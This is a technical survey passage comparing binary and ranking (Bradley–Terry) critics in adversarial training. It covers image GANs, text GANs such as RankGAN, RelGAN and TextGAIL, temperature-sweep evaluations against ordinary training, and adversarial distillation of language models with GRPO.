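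A second text can also help a real critic, whose abilities are limited. Suppose the critic cannot solve a math problem. If it is given only the answer 36, it has little basis for judging it. If it is given two solutions, ending in 36 and 42, it still cannot tell which is the expert's, but at least one must be wrong, and it can look for the step where they diverge. It may be able to check that step even if it could not have solved the whole problem. When the final answers agree, it can declare a tie without being able to evaluate either solution.

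A critic that can only tell whether two answers match may not be enough to train the generator. Suppose it declares a tie when the answers match and picks a winner at random when they differ. A wrong answer then wins half the time, so the generator gains by being right only if a tie earns more than half the reward for a win.

The benefit of a second text should also depend on the task. Cai and colleagues used a puzzle in which the generator combines four numbers to make 24. A critic can check a proposed solution by doing the arithmetic, so the expert's solution adds little. They also used general mathematics problems, for which checking an answer often means solving the problem, so an expert's answer should help a weak critic much more.

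### Limited critics and limited data

The free constant in the Bradley–Terry score can also help a critic with limited capacity. A binary critic has to learn both the right level of scores for each prompt and the differences between answers, and a small network may have to fit one less accurately to fit the other.

Ma and Collins (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models*, analysed this problem in a related setting, where language models learn to distinguish the real next word from randomly drawn "noise" words. With a binary loss, the model classifies each word separately, while with a ranking loss it learns to pick the real word out of the whole set. They proved that, given enough data, the ranking loss leads to the right probabilities if the model can represent the right differences between word scores within each context. The binary loss also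 requires the model to represent the right absolute scores.

Their counterexample has two contexts and two words. The true probabilities of the words are 1/4 and 3/4 in the first context, and 1/2 each in the second. The model has one adjustable number for the first word in the first context and another that the other three combinations share. It can represent every comparison correctly if the shared number is three times the other. But the binary loss also depends on the actual probabilities, and the shared number cannot equal both 3/4 and 1/2. The best compromise is the average of 3/4, 1/2 and 1/2, which is 7/12. The binary loss therefore gives odds of 1/4 to 7/12, or 3 to 7, in the first context, however much data there is, while the ranking loss recovers the true odds of 1 to 3.

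This is a real advantage in capacity, but it was hard to find in practice. Ma and Collins tested both losses on a standard collection of English text, using recurrent networks of three sizes and four numbers of noise words. The binary loss did better in 11 of the 12 comparisons. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. For the smallest network with 1,600 noise words, perplexity was 104.8 with the binary loss and 110.6 with the ranking loss. Ma and Collins suggest that the networks were flexible enough to learn the levels anyway.

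With an added penalty that kept the levels steady, the ranking loss did better in the medium network (79.8 against 82.5) and the large one (75.0 against 75.7), but slightly worse in the small one (105.4 against 104.8). These networks were language models, not critics, but the result suggests that the free constant matters little when the network is large, and the critics in recent language-model systems are far larger than these networks.

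Statistical theory also suggests that the two losses should give similar results. A model's regret is how far its performance falls short of the best possible. *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Bipartite Ranking via Strongly Proper Losses* (2012) bounds a scoring function's regret at ranking in terms of its regret on binary losses, and *Consistent Multilabel Ranking through Univariate Losses* (2012) proves a similar theorem for the logistic loss, which binary critics use. A classifier that is close to ideal at its own task must therefore also be close to ideal at ranking.

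Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, reached a similar conclusion about reward models that learn from human preferences. They argue that a reward model only has to put answers in the right order, and that both Bradley–Terry models and classifiers can do this. They compared the approaches in more than 12,000 training runs and report that classifiers worked well. The right order is enough for choosing the best of several answers. But GRPO also uses the spacing between scores, so two reward models that agree on the order can still train a generator differently.

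### Whether comparison makes training easier

The strongest argument for comparison is about how training reaches the ideal. Most of the evidence comes from image generation, where researchers have tested the Bradley–Terry loss under the name "relativistic" loss.

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2018), in *The relativistic discriminator*, proposed a critic that estimates the probability that a real image is more realistic than a generated one. The critic scores each image separately and subtracts one score from the other, so it is a separable ranking critic. Because the generator trains to reverse the comparison, its loss also includes the real image's score.

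Jolicoeur-Martineau argued that a binary critic does not use the fact that half of the images it sees are fake. If the generator improves until every image looks real, the critic may classify them all as real, when the sensible probability for each would be one half. In true divergence minimization, which the original theory describes, the critic's probability for real images should fall towards one half as its probability for generated images rises. An ordinary generator update raises only the probability for generated images. These arguments apply to a critic that lags behind its generator, because an ideal binary critic's probabilities for real and generated images already move towards one half as the generator improves.

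The two losses also weight real and generated examples differently. Suppose a real example scores 5 and a generated one scores 1. The binary loss raises the real score with a gradient of size 0.007 and lowers the generated score with one of size 0.73, so the real example contributes less than 1% of the total. Jolicoeur-Martineau argues that the critic may then stop learning what real data looks like. The Bradley–Terry loss gives both scores a gradient of size 0.018, but its gradients shrink faster once the critic separates a pair well. At scores of 5 and −5, they are 0.00005, compared with 0.007 under the binary loss.

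The experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and measured image quality by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. A lower FID is better. Besides the paired loss, Jolicoeur-Martineau tested a version that compares each real image's score with the average score of generated images, and each generated image's score with the average score of real ones.

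| Training set-up | Binary loss | Paired loss | Averaged loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable, one critic update per generator update | 40.64 | 36.61 | 31.98 |
| Stable, five critic updates and a lower learning rate | 41.32 | 55.29 | 37.92 |
| High learning rate | 154.20 | 50.95 | 55.55 |
| Different optimizer momentum | 35.29 | 45.12 | 43.46 |
| No batch normalization | 35.54 | 37.11 | 41.96 |
| Different activation function | 59.17 | 77.21 | 54.42 |

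The paired loss beat the binary loss in two of the six set-ups, and the averaged loss beat it in four. Each figure comes from one run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

The results on cat photographs favoured comparison more clearly. At 64 by 64 pixels, the binary system's FID (lower is better) varied between 17 and 311 during training, while the paired system's stayed between 19 and 42. At 128 by 128 pixels, the binary system got stuck within a few steps, while the averaged version reached an FID of 21.

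Sun, Fang and Schwing (2020) offered a theoretical explanation in *Towards a Better Global Loss Landscape of GANs*. They call a loss "separable" if it treats real and generated examples independently, as the losses of binary critics do here. They considered a generator that places a fixed number of points and tries to cover an equal number of real ones. For each arrangement of points, they calculated the generator's loss against the best possible critic and asked whether the generator could get stuck in a "bad basin", an arrangement that is not the best but from which every small move makes the loss worse.

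The losses below are for two real points. Sun and colleagues calculated the first two columns. Their paired loss permanently pairs each generated point with one real point. The last column averages the same formula over all four possible pairs.

| Position of the two generated points | Binary loss | Paired loss, fixed partners | Paired loss, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One on each real point | −0.693 | −0.693 | −0.693 |
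| Both on the same real point | −0.477 | −0.347 | −0.347 |
| One on a real point, the other elsewhere | −0.347 | −0.347 if it is on its partner, otherwise 0 | −0.173 |
| Neither on a real point | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A generator that has put both of its points on the same real point has collapsed. To recover, it must move one of them to the other real point. This move first raises the binary loss from −0.477 to −0.347, so gradient descent tends to push the point back. With fixed partners, the generator can move the point that is not on its partner without raising the loss, and the loss falls when that point reaches its partner.

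Sun and colleagues proved that, with n distinct real points, the binary loss has nⁿ − n! bad basins, one for each way of placing every generated point on a real point so that at least two share the same one. That makes 21 for three points and almost ten billion for ten. The paired loss has none, because from any arrangement there is a path to the best one along which the loss never rises. The main theorems assume that the critic can be any continuous function and is always optimal. Sun and colleagues extended the results to neural networks with enough capacity, but acknowledged that training may not find such a path.

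The result also depends on the fixed partners. Jolicoeur-Martineau's loss and the Bradley–Terry loss in the theorem about ideal scores both use independently drawn real and generated examples. Over many batches, every real example can be paired with every kind of generated one, which corresponds to the last column. In that column, moving a point away from the collapsed arrangement raises the loss from −0.347 to −0.173, so the bad basin returns. The proof therefore does not explain why comparison would prevent collapse under random pairing.

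Comparison helped in experiments by Sun and colleagues. In a test with two clusters of points, training with the paired loss escaped collapse about three times faster. For CIFAR-10, they used a residual network, a common design for images, with spectral normalization, which limits how sharply the critic's score can change. There, the paired loss was most useful with small networks.

| Width of both networks | Binary loss, FID | Paired loss, FID |
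|---|---|---|
| Full | 20.13 | 19.31 |
| Half | 23.29 | 21.78 |
| Quarter | 45.20 | 31.26 |

On STL-10, another photo dataset, the gap at quarter width was only 1.5 points. Sun and colleagues note that wide networks, long training, good starting points and careful tuning can help a binary system avoid or escape bad basins.

Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) proved in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* that the paired loss alone does not always converge under gradient descent. It does converge with a gradient penalty, which penalizes sharp changes in the critic's score when an image changes slightly, if training starts close enough to equilibrium and takes small enough steps. Binary systems with such a penalty have the same guarantee, so the guarantee is not an advantage of comparison.

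The best direct evidence for comparison is a single test on Stacked MNIST, a set of simple digit images with 1,000 equally common types. With gradient penalties on both real and generated images, the paired system produced all 1,000 types and the binary system produced 693. With a penalty on real images only, both systems failed early in training. Using both penalties made training stable, and comparison then made the output more varied.

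Huang and colleagues later built R3GAN, an image generator that uses the paired loss. On photographs of faces, replacing the loss in a stripped-down baseline reduced the FID from 12.46 to 11.65. Modernizing the networks then reduced it to 7.05, so most of the improvement in image quality came from the networks.

### From images to text

The image results may not apply to text, because an image generator can gradually move one picture towards another, while a text generator can only change the probabilities of fixed sentences. Sun and colleagues point out that the binary loss has no bad basins when a generator can adjust its probabilities directly. For example, if the generator produces only sentence A and the reference source produces A and B equally often, every shift of probability from A to B lowers the loss until the two are equally likely. The same is true of the Bradley–Terry loss.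 Real text generators are neural networks, in which changing one sentence's probability affects others. Training can therefore still go wrong, but the theorem about moving points does not describe how.

Reinforcement learning also creates a problem that neither loss removes. A generator learns only from the sentences it samples, so if it almost never writes B, the critic can rarely reward B, even if it would score B highly.

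Part of the relativistic method also has no effect under GRPO. In the image systems, the generator's loss includes the real example's score. A text system could copy this by subtracting the reference answer's score from each generated answer's score. But with a separable critic and one reference answer per prompt, this shifts every reward in the group by the same amount, and GRPO cancels such shifts. Any benefit from this kind of comparison must therefore come from how it trains the critic.

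## Later text GANs and the comparison with ordinary training

Between 2018 and 2021, several groups followed RankGAN in replacing the binary critic with some kind of comparison, while others asked whether adversarial training improved text generators at all. The generators in this now dated work were small, and most were trained only on captions or news sentences. The work is still useful here because a few experiments changed only the critic, from labelling texts to comparing them.

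The baseline in these studies is ordinary training, also called maximum likelihood estimation because it makes the reference text as probable as possible. Almost every text GAN begins with ordinary training, so the adversarial stage is worthwhile only if it improves the generator that ordinary training produced.

Researchers had reason to expect adversarial training to improve on ordinary training. In ordinary training, the generator predicts each word from the human-written words before it, but in use it continues from its own words, and an early mistake can lead it into sentences unlike any it was trained on. This mismatch, called exposure bias, should be smaller for an adversarially trained generator because it trains on its own text.

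### Comparison with the generator's own earlier text

In *Self-Adversarial Learning with Comparative Discrimination for Text Generation*, Zhou, Ge and colleagues (2020) compare each new sentence with sentences that the same generator wrote earlier in training, whereas RankGAN compares it with human sentences. A joint critic reads two sentences and gives probabilities for three verdicts: the first is better than the second, it is worse, or the two are indistinguishable.

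The critic's training labels come from the source of each sentence. A human sentence paired with a generated one is labelled better, the reverse pair is labelled worse, and two sentences from the same source are labelled indistinguishable. A set of 64 human and 64 generated sentences yields 8,128 different pairs, whereas a binary critic would get 128 labelled examples from it.

These labels alone would teach the critic that any two generated sentences are equally bad, which would not help it compare a generator's current output with its earlier output. Zhou and colleagues therefore added pairs of sentences from the ordinary training stage, and labelled those from late in the stage as better than those from near its beginning.

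To reward a new sentence, the critic compares it with recent sentences from a stored pool of the generator's output. At the start of adversarial training, the reward is

P(better) − 0.1 × P(worse),

and the verdict "indistinguishable" earns nothing. If the three probabilities are 0.6 for better, 0.3 for indistinguishable and 0.1 for worse, the reward is 0.59. The small penalty leaves the generator fairly free to experiment.

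Zhou and colleagues argue that self-comparison eases two problems, sparse rewards and mode collapse. A binary critic gives near-zero rewards early in training, but a generator can beat its own earlier attempts much more easily than it can pass for human. A binary critic may also keep rewarding the same fluent sentence each time the generator produces it, which encourages mode collapse. Under self-comparison, that sentence gets a high reward while the earlier samples are poor, but the reward shrinks as the pool of samples fills with equally good sentences.

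How much of this comes from the comparison itself? One can work it out for an ideal critic trained only on the source labels. Let D(a) be the ideal binary critic's probability that the new sentence a is human, and D(b) the same for an earlier sentence b. If half of the training sentences are human and the pairs are random, the ideal probability of "better" is D(a)(1 − D(b)), because a must be human and b generated. The probability of "worse" is (1 − D(a))D(b). The reward is then

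D(a)(1 − D(b)) − 0.1(1 − D(a))D(b) = D(a)(1 − 0.9D(b)) − 0.1D(b).

| D for the new sentence | D for the earlier sentences | Binary reward | Self-adversarial reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The first three rows support the argument about the fluent sentence. But for any fixed pool of earlier sentences, the reward equals the binary critic's probability times one constant, plus a second constant. It ranks new sentences in the same order with the same relative spacing, so a method that standardizes rewards, such as GRPO, would produce identical updates from either critic.

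The last row shows that rewards remain sparse even with an ideal critic of this kind. A sentence twice as convincing as its predecessors still receives a reward of only 0.02, because the critic rates all of them as almost certainly machine-written. Any improvement has to come from the additional pairs, which train the critic to distinguish generated sentences by quality. A binary critic could be trained on similar data, for example by labeling late samples as real and early ones as fake.

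Self-comparison also protects only partly against collapse, because it reduces the reward for repeating a sentence but doesn't push the generator away from it. Suppose the generator writes one good sentence almost every time. Each repeat receives a reward close to zero, but any sentence that the critic scores lower receives a lower reward, so training still discourages those alternatives.

Zhou and colleagues report that their system produced better and more diverse text than earlier text GANs and performed more stably. They also reran RankGAN and found that it did worse than ordinary training on real text. However, they measured each system without varying the sampling temperature, which turned out to matter a great deal in comparisons with ordinary training.

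### The relativistic loss on text

*RelGAN* (Nie, Narodytska and Patel, 2019) uses the paired "relativistic" loss for text, which Jolicoeur-Martineau had proposed for images. Its critic is therefore separable and is trained with a Bradley–Terry loss.

RelGAN uses a continuous approximation to the random choice of words instead of reinforcement learning. It also has a more powerful generator, with a memory whose parts exchange information at each word. Its critic scores each sentence using 64 different sets of word vectors and averages the scores.

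RelGAN scored well above the older systems on news sentences. The table shows BLEU against held-out text, the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of real text under the generator (a measure of coverage), and the average human rating on a scale of 1 to 5. Nie and colleagues had ten people rate each of 100 sentences per system. The two RelGAN rows differ in a setting that trades quality against variety.

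| System | BLEU-2 | BLEU-5 | NLL of real text (lower is better) | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.768 | 0.126 | 2.382 | 2.75 |
| SeqGAN | 0.777 | 0.138 | 2.773 | 2.59 |
| RankGAN | 0.727 | 0.101 | 3.345 | 2.45 |
| LeakGAN | 0.826 | 0.272 | 2.356 | 3.01 |
| RelGAN, quality setting | 0.881 | 0.319 | 2.482 | 3.41 |
| RelGAN, variety setting | 0.837 | 0.265 | 2.285 | 3.29 |
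| Human text | – | – | – | 4.45 |

The baseline with ordinary training used an older type of generator than RelGAN, so the two differ in more than how they were trained. When Nie and colleagues tested RelGAN's main components one at a time, BLEU on captions fell with the older generator, with a single set of word vectors, and with basic reinforcement learning in place of the continuous approximation. In the last case, the gradients were so noisy that the adversarial stage brought no improvement, even with the relativistic loss.

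Nie and colleagues also varied the loss. On synthetic data, they tried the relativistic loss, the binary loss and a hinge loss, which ignores examples that the critic already classifies correctly by a comfortable margin. They kept the relativistic loss because it did best. On captions, they averaged six runs for each loss. The relativistic and binary losses both beat the hinge loss, and they did not rank either above the other. This test isolates the comparison well because only the loss changed. On real text, the comparison made no clear difference.

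### How RankGAN fared in other hands

RankGAN received the lowest human rating in the table, below both SeqGAN and ordinary training, whereas Lin and colleagues had found RankGAN better than SeqGAN. The gap between RankGAN and SeqGAN is small compared with the spread of individual ratings, which was about one point, but these ratings do not support the original claim.

In their Texygen benchmark, Zhu and colleagues trained each system on 10,000 image captions and tested it on another 10,000. They introduced Self-BLEU to measure variety. It computes each generated sentence's BLEU score using the other generated sentences as references, so a high value means the generated sentences are repetitive.

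| System | BLEU-2 / BLEU-5, training captions | BLEU-2 / BLEU-5, held-out captions | Self-BLEU-2 / Self-BLEU-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.921 / 0.392 | 0.731 / 0.189 | 0.916 / 0.408 |
| SeqGAN | 0.917 / 0.348 | 0.745 / 0.180 | 0.950 / 0.489 |
| RankGAN | 0.937 / 0.414 | 0.743 / 0.156 | 0.959 / 0.618 |
| LeakGAN | 0.926 / 0.470 | 0.746 / 0.230 | 0.966 / 0.780 |

RankGAN scored higher than ordinary training on five-word sequences from its training captions, but lowest of these four systems on those from new captions. This and its high Self-BLEU suggest that it was reusing stretches of its training text. A BLEU score against the training set would not have shown the problem.

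Zhu and colleagues also measured whether words have the same semantic relationships in generated text as in real text. On this measure, RankGAN and every other adversarial system except LeakGAN worsened once the adversarial stage started.

*Jointly Measuring Diversity and Quality in Text Generation Models* (Montahaei, Alihosseini and Soleymani Baghshah, 2019) reran the systems using Texygen's implementations and got results more favourable to ranking critics. It used measures intended to penalize both bad sentences and missing variety. One is the Fréchet BERT Distance, a text version of the FID used for images, which is based on vectors from the pretrained language model BERT. On news text, RankGAN's distance was 5.10 and SeqGAN's was 5.96, where lower is better, and RankGAN's sentences repeated each other less. RankGAN's output was therefore less varied than SeqGAN's in one benchmark and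 more varied in this one, which used different text.

Both fell short of ordinary training. On captions, RankGAN's Fréchet distance was 3.57, compared with 1.97 for ordinary training and 0.46 for real captions. This gap was not visible in BLEU-2, a quality score, on which RankGAN got 0.927 and real captions got 0.926.

### Sweeping the temperature

Caccia and colleagues used temperature to explain why such scores had misled the field. Temperature is a number by which the program divides a generator's internal scores before the softmax turns them into word probabilities. If three words have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 at a temperature of 1, those become 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11 at 0.5, and 0.87, 0.11 and 0.02 at 0.25. Lowering the temperature leads the generator to make fewer odd choices, but it also makes the sentences more alike.

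Caccia and colleagues found that a model with ordinary training on news text produced nonsense at a temperature of 2, grammatical but often incoherent sentences at 1, and good sentences that were still varied at 0.7.

Earlier papers had compared all systems at a temperature of 1 and reported BLEU or oracle NLL, neither of which penalizes repetition. This favoured adversarial training. Caccia and colleagues tracked how random a generator's choices were and found that the randomness dropped sharply as soon as the adversarial updates began. An adversarially trained generator at a temperature of 1 therefore behaves somewhat like an ordinary one at a lower temperature. Its higher BLEU score may come only from this reduced randomness, which anyone could get by lowering an ordinary generator's temperature.

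A temperature sweep generates text from each system at many temperatures and plots quality against diversity, which gives each system a curve instead of a single point. If one system's curve is better than another's along its whole length, that system writes better text at every level of diversity. If the curves cross, which system is better depends on how much diversity is wanted.

Tuning every published system would have taken too much computation, so Caccia and colleagues built their own, based on SeqGAN with improvements from several later papers. For each dataset, they searched 300 configurations of this system and 50 of ordinary training. They also swept SeqGAN and LeakGAN on synthetic data, along with two methods that avoid reinforcement learning: FM-GAN, which matches the features of real and generated text, and cooperative training, whose objective is close to maximum likelihood.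 For RankGAN and for MaliGAN, which uses a binary critic and rescales the rewards, they used one data point each that others had published.

Ordinary training produced better text than every GAN in the comparison at every level of diversity. Cooperative training matched ordinary training on synthetic data but did worse on real text. The following scores are for news.

| System | BLEU-2 | BLEU-5 | Self-BLEU-2 | Self-BLEU-5 |
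|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqGAN | 0.72 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.27 |
| RankGAN | 0.69 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| LeakGAN | 0.84 | 0.27 | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| Ordinary training, temperature 0.8 | 0.93 | 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.41 |
| Training data | 0.86 | 0.23 | 0.86 | 0.24 |

At a temperature of 0.8, ordinary training beats LeakGAN on both quality and variety. Ordinary training also has much higher BLEU than RankGAN, but its text is more repetitive, so comparing the two requires the curve as well as these two rows. On captions, ordinary training beats RankGAN on both quality and variety, with a BLEU-5 of 0.21 to RankGAN's 0.16 and a Self-BLEU-5 of 0.38 to RankGAN's 0.62.

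The table also shows ordinary training outscoring real news on BLEU, which is a reason to distrust the measure. When Caccia and colleagues set the temperature so that BLEU matched the training data's, the sentences made little sense. In *Training Language GANs from Scratch* (de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues, 2019), a simple model picked each word by counting which words followed the previous four. Its sentences were very poor, but its BLEU-5 score was 20.67 on a 100-point scale, against 20.73 for real text.

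Caccia and colleagues therefore repeated the sweep with two other measures. For quality, they trained a language model on real text and checked how well it predicted the generated text. For diversity, they trained a language model on generated text and checked how well it predicted real text, which it does poorly if the generated text covers only a few kinds of sentence. Ordinary training again did better than the GANs.

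In *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation*, Semeniuta, Severyn and Gelly (2018) also found that an ordinary language model did at least as well as any GAN they tested, and that adversarial learning consistently hurt performance when they searched for the best settings. The best configurations of Caccia and colleagues' own GAN combined a long stage of ordinary training with the smallest adversarial learning rate, so the GAN did best when the adversarial stage changed the generator least.

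All the reinforcement learning systems in the sweep by Caccia and colleagues had binary critics, which limits the sweep as evidence about ranking critics. Montahaei and colleagues ran a sweep that included RankGAN. On news text, ordinary training came first of four and RankGAN third, so a ranking critic did not keep RankGAN from doing worse than ordinary training, as SeqGAN and MaliGAN also did.

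Adversarial training also did not need a ranking critic to be stable. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues trained the generator ScratchGAN with a binary critic and no stage of ordinary training, which earlier systems had barely managed. They used very large batches, gave a reward after every word, and restrained the critic so that it could not memorize the training text. None of 50 runs with different random starting points diverged or collapsed.

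ScratchGAN performed roughly as well as ordinary training. On a large collection of Wikipedia text, its output was closer to real text on a measure that compares the statistics of whole sentences, with a distance of 0.045 versus 0.118 for ordinary training. On news, however, its perplexity on real text was 154, versus 42 for ordinary training. Perplexity favours ordinary training, which minimizes it, but a gap this large suggests that ScratchGAN gave many human sentences too little probability. The larger batches improved ScratchGAN more than any other change, and would presumably help a ranking critic too.

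### The reply from pretrained models

The critique applies to small generators trained from scratch to write sentences without a prompt. One reply is that this setup was the wrong test. Wu, Li and Yu (2020), in *TextGAIL*, suspected that earlier critics had learned too little about language to guide a generator. They used pretrained models, with GPT-2 (117 million parameters) as the generator and RoBERTa (125 million) as the critic, and added tasks in which the generator responds to a prompt.

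In one of these, CommonGEN, the generator receives three words and must write a sentence using them. In another, ROCStories, it writes the ending of a short story. Ordinary training teaches the model to predict one word at a time, and its loss doesn't separately measure whether the finished sentence does what the prompt asked. For the words "field", "look" and "stand", one of the ordinarily trained model's sentences was "looks at the wall and the wall stands", which leaves out "field". A critic that judges the whole sentence can penalize that omission.

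Wu and colleagues call their critic contrastive. It is separable, because the same network scores the human answer and the generated answer separately, each with the prompt. A softmax over the two scores gives the Bradley–Terry probabilities. The generator's reward is the probability that its answer beats the human one, σ(g − h), where g and h are the scores of the generated and human answers.

The human answer therefore affects the reward. This effect would cancel under GRPO, but it remains here because Wu and colleagues standardized rewards across a batch of different prompts. Suppose that for one prompt the human answer scores 4 and the generated answer scores 3, while for another the human answer scores 0 and the generated answer scores 1. A critic that scores only the generated answers gives rewards of σ(3) = 0.95 and σ(1) = 0.73, so the first answer gets the higher reward. The contrastive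 critic gives σ(3 − 4) = 0.27 and σ(1 − 0) = 0.73, so the higher reward goes to the second answer, which outscored the human one.

Wu and colleagues replaced this critic with a binary one that reads a single answer. The table gives their results on CommonGEN. Distinct-2 is the percentage of word pairs in the output that are distinct, so a higher score means more varied text.

| System | BLEU-2 | Distinct-2 |
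|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 15.74 | 8.66 |
| TextGAIL | 16.23 | 9.50 |
| TextGAIL with a binary critic | 13.72 | 8.40 |
| TextGAIL with a critic that had no pretraining | 15.14 | 9.14 |

Of the text GAN experiments described here, this one gives the strongest result for comparison. Adversarial training left the generator worse than ordinary training on both measures with the binary critic, but better with the contrastive critic. Changing the critic raised BLEU by 2.5 points, more than pretraining the critic did. But the result comes from a single task, and Wu and colleagues report no spread across runs for the ablation. The test also changes both the training loss and the reward, which in the contrastive version takes the human answer into account. Testing a binary critic whose reward subtracts the human answer's score would show which change mattered.

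Comparison alone did not keep training stable either. TextGAIL failed without PPO, a reinforcement learning method that limits the size of each update. It also failed without human answers in the generator's training batches. These answers made up 30% of each batch at the start and carried a fixed high reward. Wu and colleagues describe this as similar to mixing in ordinary training. TextGAIL's results are therefore partly due to ordinary training, the method it was meant to improve on.

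The comparison with ordinary training meets the standard Caccia and colleagues set. Wu and colleagues swept the temperature from 0.1 to 1 for both methods, starting from the same pretrained generator. TextGAIL had the better curve on captions and on both tasks with prompts, but the two methods did not differ significantly on news. Wu and colleagues also asked five people to choose between the two systems' outputs for each of 100 examples per task.

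| Task | Preferred TextGAIL | Preferred ordinary training | Could not decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions, no prompt | 31.2% | 27.6% | 41.2% |
| News, no prompt | 44.2% | 44.2% | 11.6% |
| Sentence from three words | 59.6% | 34.6% | 5.8% |
| Story ending | 60.5% | 23.4% | 16.1% |

The reply therefore answers the original critique for tasks with a prompt, but not for text generated without one. This fits the idea that a critic helps most when a sentence can be fluent but wrong. It doesn't show that adversarial training is the only remedy, since a reward for using all three words would directly address the most obvious failure on CommonGEN.

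Wu and colleagues also tested what the critic had learned by having it choose between two endings to a story, only one of which made sense. The critic picked the right one 79.1% of the time without training on the test, compared with 69.6% for an ordinarily trained GPT-2 that chose the more probable ending. A critic with no pretraining got 51.2%, about the same as guessing. The rewards evidently carried some information about meaning, and most of it came from the pretraining.

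The TextGAIL paper did not test directly for gaming. Its closest experiment used a new detector, trained from RoBERTa to tell generated story endings from human ones. The detector was right 94% of the time on the ordinarily trained generator's endings and 77% of the time on TextGAIL's, where 50% is chance. The generator had therefore learned more than how to fool its own critic. But the detector started from the same pretrained network as the critic, so it may have missed some of the same flaws.

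## Comparing critics in language-model training

In late 2025, two groups used ranking critics to train language models with billions of parameters. Chi and colleagues used a separable critic with the Bradley–Terry loss to train a small model on a larger model's answers. Cai and colleagues used a joint critic to teach a model to reason from experts' answers. Each group also ran its system with a binary critic, so both papers directly test what comparison adds.

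### Learning from a teacher's answers

Chi and colleagues' Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD) trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher" that returns only text. The usual method is to train the student on the teacher's answers. In GAD, the student also writes its own answers, and a critic judges how closely they resemble the teacher's.

The critic starts as a copy of the student, with an added layer that turns the network's state at the last token of an answer into a single score. Training has five steps:

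1. In a warm-up pass through the data, the student learns to reproduce the teacher's answers by ordinary training. The critic meanwhile learns to score the teacher's answers above the student's.
2. The student writes eight answers to each prompt.
3. The critic scores each answer, and GRPO uses the raw scores as rewards to update the student.
4. The training program pairs each of the eight answers with the teacher's answer to the same prompt, and updates the critic to lower the average Bradley–Terry loss over the eight pairs.
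5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for two more passes through the data.

The teacher was OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat, and the 200,000 prompts came from LMSYS, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The students had between 3 and 14 billion parameters.

Warming up both the student and the critic improved the results. A 7-billion-parameter student scored 50.8 on LMSYS test prompts with the full procedure and 49.7 without its own warm-up. Without the critic's warm-up it scored 49.0, slightly below the 49.2 from ordinary training alone. Chi and colleagues think that an untrained critic is too weak to give useful feedback, and that a student without a warm-up differs so much from the teacher that the critic can tell them apart too easily.

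These scores come from another model, GPT-4o, which wrote a reference answer to each test prompt and then rated both the student's answer and its own from 1 to 10. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), who reran the system for *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* with the same judging prompt, divided the student's rating by the sum of the two ratings and multiplied by 100. A score of 50 therefore means the two answers were rated equally. If the reference answer gets 8 out of 10, one point near the middle of this scale equals about 0.3 on the 1-to-10 rating, so the differences below are modest.

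| Student | LMSYS: untrained / ordinary training / GAD | Three other test sets, average: untrained / ordinary training / GAD |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 45.8 / 47.5 / 48.9 | 46.0 / 46.2 / 47.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 48.7 / 49.2 / 50.8 | 48.3 / 48.3 / 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 50.0 / 50.6 / 52.1 | 49.5 / 49.1 / 51.0 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 44.0 / 47.6 / 48.1 | 46.6 / 47.4 / 48.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 46.9 / 49.7 / 50.3 | 47.6 / 48.4 / 49.5 |

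GAD did better than ordinary training for every student, most clearly on the three test sets whose prompts did not come from LMSYS. On those sets, ordinary training barely helped the Qwen students and slightly hurt the largest one.

The judge's scores need some caution because GPT-4o rated the 14-billion-parameter student above its teacher on all four test sets. It may have favored longer answers, since the student's LMSYS answers averaged 439 tokens after training, up from 322 before, while the teacher's averaged 329. However, human raters also preferred GAD's answers to those of the untrained or ordinarily trained student. In almost every comparison, they chose GAD's answers more than half the time and rated them worse less than 30% of the time.

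### Changing only the loss

For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen student, Chi and colleagues replaced the Bradley–Terry loss with the binary loss, which they call cross-entropy. They also tried a larger critic with the Bradley–Terry loss.

| Training of the 3B student | LMSYS | Three other test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training only | 47.5 | 46.2 |
| GAD, binary loss | 47.9 | 46.4 |
| GAD, Bradley–Terry loss | 48.9 | 47.9 |
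| GAD, Bradley–Terry loss, 7B critic | 47.8 | 46.9 |

The adversarial stage improved on ordinary training by 0.4 points on LMSYS and 0.2 elsewhere with the binary loss, compared with 1.4 and 1.7 with the Bradley–Terry loss. If these figures are taken at face value, most of GAD's benefit for this student depended on comparison.

The result is the cleanest evidence for the Bradley–Terry loss in language-model training, because the two critics have the same architecture and read the same text. But it comes from a single student, and Chi and colleagues do not report the spread across training runs. For comparison, the last row of the table shows that giving the student a larger critic lowered the score about as much as switching to the binary loss, although one would expect a larger critic to judge better. Small changes to the balance between the two models can evidently shift the score by a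 point.

The reason the binary loss did worse is also unclear. If the binary critic's reward is its logit, ideal critics of both kinds give GRPO the same advantages, so the difference must come from how real critics learn or from the scale of the reward. Chi and colleagues do not specify whether the binary version used the logit or the probability as the student's reward. They credit the Bradley–Terry loss with more stable training, but give no measurements of stability for the two losses. One plausible reason is that a binary critic also has to learn the right level of scores for each prompt, which the Bradley–Terry loss does not constrain.

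Other changes to the critic's training can matter as much. Ma and colleagues trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter students on the same teacher's answers. They kept the Bradley–Terry loss but drew half of the critic's pairs from earlier in training, which improved the students' results by 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points on average, depending on the student and the judge.

### A critic that can declare a tie

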